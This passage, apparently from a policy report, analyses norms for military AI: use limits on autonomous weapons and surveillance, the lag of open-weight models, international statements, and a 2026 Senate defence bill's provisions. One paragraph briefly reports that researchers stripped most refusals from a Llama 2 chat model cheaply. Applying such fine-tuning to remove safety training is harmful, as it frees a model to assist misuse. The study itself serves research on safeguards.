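This combination most resembles the nuclear industry's, with a few large companies and a government that can stop them from operating. But regulation shielded nuclear operators from much of the competition that AI developers face. The planned audits could also repeat the weakness of Responsible Care, since an auditor might confirm that a company follows its own minimum standards without finding out whether its models are safe. Government tests are more promising because they measure what a model can do.

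Use limits have almost none of these features. Congress could write them into law, but no outsider audits them, no institution penalises a company for dropping one, and the largest buyer opposes them.

Buyers' motives explain much of the difference. The Pentagon wanted honest contractors because fraud cost it money, and the State Department wanted disciplined guards because Nisour Square had damaged its work in Iraq. In both cases the code protected the buyer as well as the public. A test of how often a model misidentifies targets would do the same, since commanders want weapons that hit the right targets, but a ban on mass surveillance would restrain the buyer. Developers have similar incentives. They gain from preventing embarrassing failures, as chemical companies gained from preventing accidents, but they can lose contracts by refusing surveillance work.

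### Where the comparison fails

Researchers could test the effect of Responsible Care because the law made members and non-members report the same emissions, but misuse of a model on a classified network leaves no public record. There are also few AI developers, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt a code at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Even if one frontier developer stayed out, it might differ from the others in many ways besides membership.

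Chemical plants also change slowly, and the industry took 16 years to move from a code to compulsory audits. AI developers release new models every few months, so a study covering a decade, like King and Lenox's, would arrive too late to correct a bad code. The worst AI failures may also be rare. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because there were too few to learn much from about any one company, and an AI developer could go years without a disaster through luck.

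The government could make some of these effects measurable. If the White House task force required the same incident reports from every supplier, including those that had not signed a code, and published the totals, researchers could at least compare the failure rates of signatories and non-signatories.

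## Whether the norms would reach other countries and developers

A rule requiring every Pentagon supplier to report its failures would cover only companies that sell to the Pentagon, and so would any limit that American developers and the Pentagon might agree on. Other armies would still choose their own suppliers, Chinese developers would answer to the Chinese government, and anyone with enough hardware could run a downloaded model.

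### Who an American agreement would leave out

Allied militaries are the easiest to reach because many of them buy American software. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the American targeting tool. But allies also have their own suppliers. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry agreed to use models from Mistral, a French developer that has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. A limit on surveillance of Americans would also not protect French or Polish citizens unless their governments rewrote it to cover them.

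Defence specialists such as Anduril and Shield AI in the United States and Helsing in Germany build their own software for drones and other weapons. Much of this software runs on the device and only has to recognise objects and steer, which does not require a frontier language model. If Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all refused to let their models control weapons, the Pentagon could still buy autonomous weapons elsewhere. A joint refusal would matter more for work that depends on large language models, such as sifting intelligence to suggest targets, but neither of Anthropic's limits prohibits that.

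Chinese developers are much less free than Anthropic to refuse their own military. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese procurement records and patents showed the military adopting models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model.

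### Why withholding a model buys only months

The best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on December 3, 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated this from benchmark scores. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap was wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months.

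This gap limits any norm that works by withholding access. If every closed developer refused to supply some new capability to a certain army, that army could probably download something similar within a few months, and nobody could take it back. Klare described this happening with Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software. Anthropic and the administration tried to restrict it, but experts soon saw that other companies, some Chinese, had similar capabilities or would have them shortly.

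An average gap on benchmarks is only a rough guide to the delay for any one use. Some kinds of surveillance, such as matching names across purchased location records, may not need the newest model, so the delay there could be zero. For an army, the delay could be longer than three months, because it also needs chips, engineers and clean data to use a downloaded model well.

Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are public. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A developer can therefore apply a norm to an open model only before publishing its weights. A rule that developers test for dangerous abilities before publication would still help, but the White House's August framework appears to exempt open models.

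For the Pentagon, the lag of American substitutes matters more than that of Chinese ones. The Senate committee's defence bill would extend an existing ban on Chinese AI to ten more companies, including Alibaba and Kimi's developer, Moonshot. It would also cover models that anyone derives from theirs, for example by fine-tuning. If the closed developers refused the Pentagon together, its best legal substitute might be about six months behind their models. That would be a real disadvantage, but the department has already accepted months of disruption to replace Claude.

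### How practice could spread without an agreement

Supporters of military cooperation can answer that standards often spread without a treaty. An ally that buys an American system usually gets its safeguards too. Allies that fight together also need to know how each other's systems behave, which gives them a reason to accept the same tests. A basic arrangement for joint testing already exists on the civilian side, where the American and British government AI testing institutes jointly evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024.

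Rivals sometimes copy each other's safeguards. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. Such a lock protects its owner against a rogue officer whatever the enemy does. A test that catches a model misidentifying targets would appeal to a rival army because it too helps its user regardless of what others do. A government that wants to watch its citizens would have no such reason to adopt a ban on mass surveillance.

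There is some evidence from China that safety norms can spread between countries. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. These commitments resembled promises Western companies had already made, such as to attack their own models to find weaknesses. But American military contracts had no obvious part in this, and the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promise failed to keep it.

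If American companies refuse to build something, a rival government may also see the refusal as weakness and a chance to get ahead in that field, or it may dismiss the refusal as propaganda. China gave other states reason to suspect propaganda in 2018, when it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that a weapon with an off switch would not count.

Chinese officials now have similar grounds for doubting American restraint. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic, the one supplier that insisted on limits, and wrote "any lawful use" into policy. An observer in Beijing would reasonably conclude that the American government does not want those limits. The American example is more believable on testing, which the administration has ordered for its own agencies.

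### What states have agreed

The table lists the main international statements on military AI. The three summit documents come from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Statement | Who joined | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | A general call for responsible military use |
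| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training, and a way to switch systems off |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | A "blueprint" on human control and risk assessment |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
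| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, late 2025 | More than 150 states in favour; the United States and Russia against | Continued work towards rules |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | 20 principles, including human responsibility and testing |

None of these statements is legally binding or lets one state inspect another's systems. Outsiders can check a few things indirectly, such as whether a state that endorsed the Political Declaration has published a policy on military AI, but they can't see whether its commanders follow it. Software makes inspection unusually hard. An inspector could count missiles in a silo, but couldn't tell by looking at a drone whether an update had stopped it from waiting for permission.

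The norms in the 2023 Political Declaration have not spread to China, and the United States, their main sponsor, has since shown less interest in extending them. It drafted the declaration, endorsed the Seoul document, and voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 (passed 152 to 4) and 2024 (passed 166 to 3). Under Trump, it voted against the next resolution and stayed out of the A Coruña declaration.

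Unlike the Political Declaration, the negotiations under the UN convention on conventional weapons include all the major military powers, among them the United States, Russia and China. The convention's expert group had two sessions scheduled for 2026, in March and from August 31 to September 4, ahead of a review conference in November. Its draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But the group's mandate did not commit anyone to a treaty, and because the forum works by consensus, a single state can block the result.

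The nuclear statement is the narrowest and the most politically impressive, because it joined two rivals. President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has let the other verify that control. The statement was also easy to accept, because neither leader wanted to give that decision to a machine. The first version of the Political Declaration contained a similar commitment, but the State Department removed it before the final version. Russia has made no such joint statement with the United States.

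None of these agreements requires states to give up mass surveillance, so the use limit for which Anthropic has the strongest argument has no international counterpart to build on.

### The Senate committee's text of June 2026

Congress could at least bind the Pentagon. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the annual defence policy bill. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill would create a new military command for autonomous systems.

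Senators had introduced several rival proposals in the days before. Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* followed on June 8, with design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the committee mostly followed a third bill, by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted this text into the draft.

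The main provision, section 1647 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with appropriate human oversight, and then sets conditions.

The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09 and defines two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 covers weapons that pose a moderate or high risk. These levels classify weapons by danger but do not specify what a person has to decide before a weapon fires, so the phrase would remain almost as vague as it is now.

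Operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves illegally or in unintended ways. More detailed duties, such as letting a commander stop the use of force at every stage, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that these detailed duties don't apply to a drone designed to work without a radio link.

The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers would look for unexpected behaviour and retest after changes. But an approval would extend to any "substantially similar" variant and last three years, a long time for models that developers replace every few months. The committee's text requires approval from one under secretary, or someone the defence secretary picks, who must consult the vice chairman of the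 Joint Chiefs of Staff, whereas the directive requires approval from three senior officials. Liang also noted that the administration wants to cut the test office's budget by two-thirds.

The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in an incident repository modeled on aviation safety. These would include cases in which a system chose a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. This is probably the most useful provision for building a development norm. However, under the text, the lessons would be shared only within the Pentagon, with no duty to share them with the companies whose models failed or with their rivals.

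The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would put the US commitment in the Biden–Xi statement into law. The bill would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

### What the text covers

The section would apply to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that helps to confirm a target, decide to attack it or plan the attack. That goes further than Directive 3000.09 and could cover a language model that checks whether a building is a barracks. A model that only produces the first list of possible targets might not be covered, because the text starts with "validation", the step at which someone confirms that a target meets the legal criteria. The bill's exceptions include systems "that are not weapon systems", which makes its scope confusing.

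The surveillance clause is much weaker than it sounds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarised it as a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The text prohibits such monitoring only where the Constitution does not permit it, and exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". It applies "regardless of the origin of the data", which would include data from brokers, but buying that data is mostly lawful. A later subsection limits the section's requirements to autonomous weapons and targeting tools, so a lawyer could argue that the clause does not cover ordinary surveillance software at all.

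Small Wars Journal was partly right to report that Kelly's provision would put Directive 3000.09 into law and effectively override Trump's June order to loosen it. A new directive could not abolish the reviews or the duty to preserve human responsibility, because both would be in the statute. But another part of the bill, section 1653, would require the Pentagon to follow the directive "or any successor directive", which would leave the Pentagon free to change much of the detail. The committee also described section 1647 as "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature", without saying who decides when that has happened.

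### Where the bill stands

The bill made little progress in the Senate after June. On July 23, Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up the bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The House had passed its own bill the day before. Liang described the version the House committee approved as sparer. It told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left more decisions to the department. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards into the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

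On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. The bill was not yet law, and the committee did not mention the AI provisions in its announcement. The June wording is therefore best read only as the Senate committee's proposal, since Congress may enact something different.

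### Whether a law would replace company norms

The June text neither forbids companies to set use limits nor protects those that do, but it would change what existing contracts allow. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, for example, depends on what law and policy require. If a court or the Pentagon read the new statute as requiring human control of such weapons, the limit would become stricter without renegotiation. Companies that accepted "any lawful use" would also benefit a little, since the law would allow less.

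A statute on autonomous weapons would probably replace company limits over time. Once Congress had decided when the military may use such weapons, a developer that demanded stricter limits would find it harder to answer the objection that elected officials should decide, though it could still decline the sale. For surveillance, the company limit would remain stricter, because the June text permits nearly everything the law already permits.

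The law would build on what developers do in testing and disclosure. Congress had already included a framework for assessing AI models in the previous year's defence act, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Section 1652 of the new bill would require any contractor whose goods or services use AI to give the Pentagon a detailed inventory of the models, their training data, and the settings of their guardrails and filters before it could win or renew a contract. The requirement would apply to Anduril, OpenAI, and French or Israeli suppliers alike. A pact among four American developers could not cover all of these companies.

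The law would not cover foreign armies that buy nothing from Pentagon suppliers, or anyone running a downloaded model for another customer. It might still affect some allies, because a manufacturer that has built a shutdown mechanism and a record of target choices into a drone for the Pentagon has little reason to remove them from the export version.
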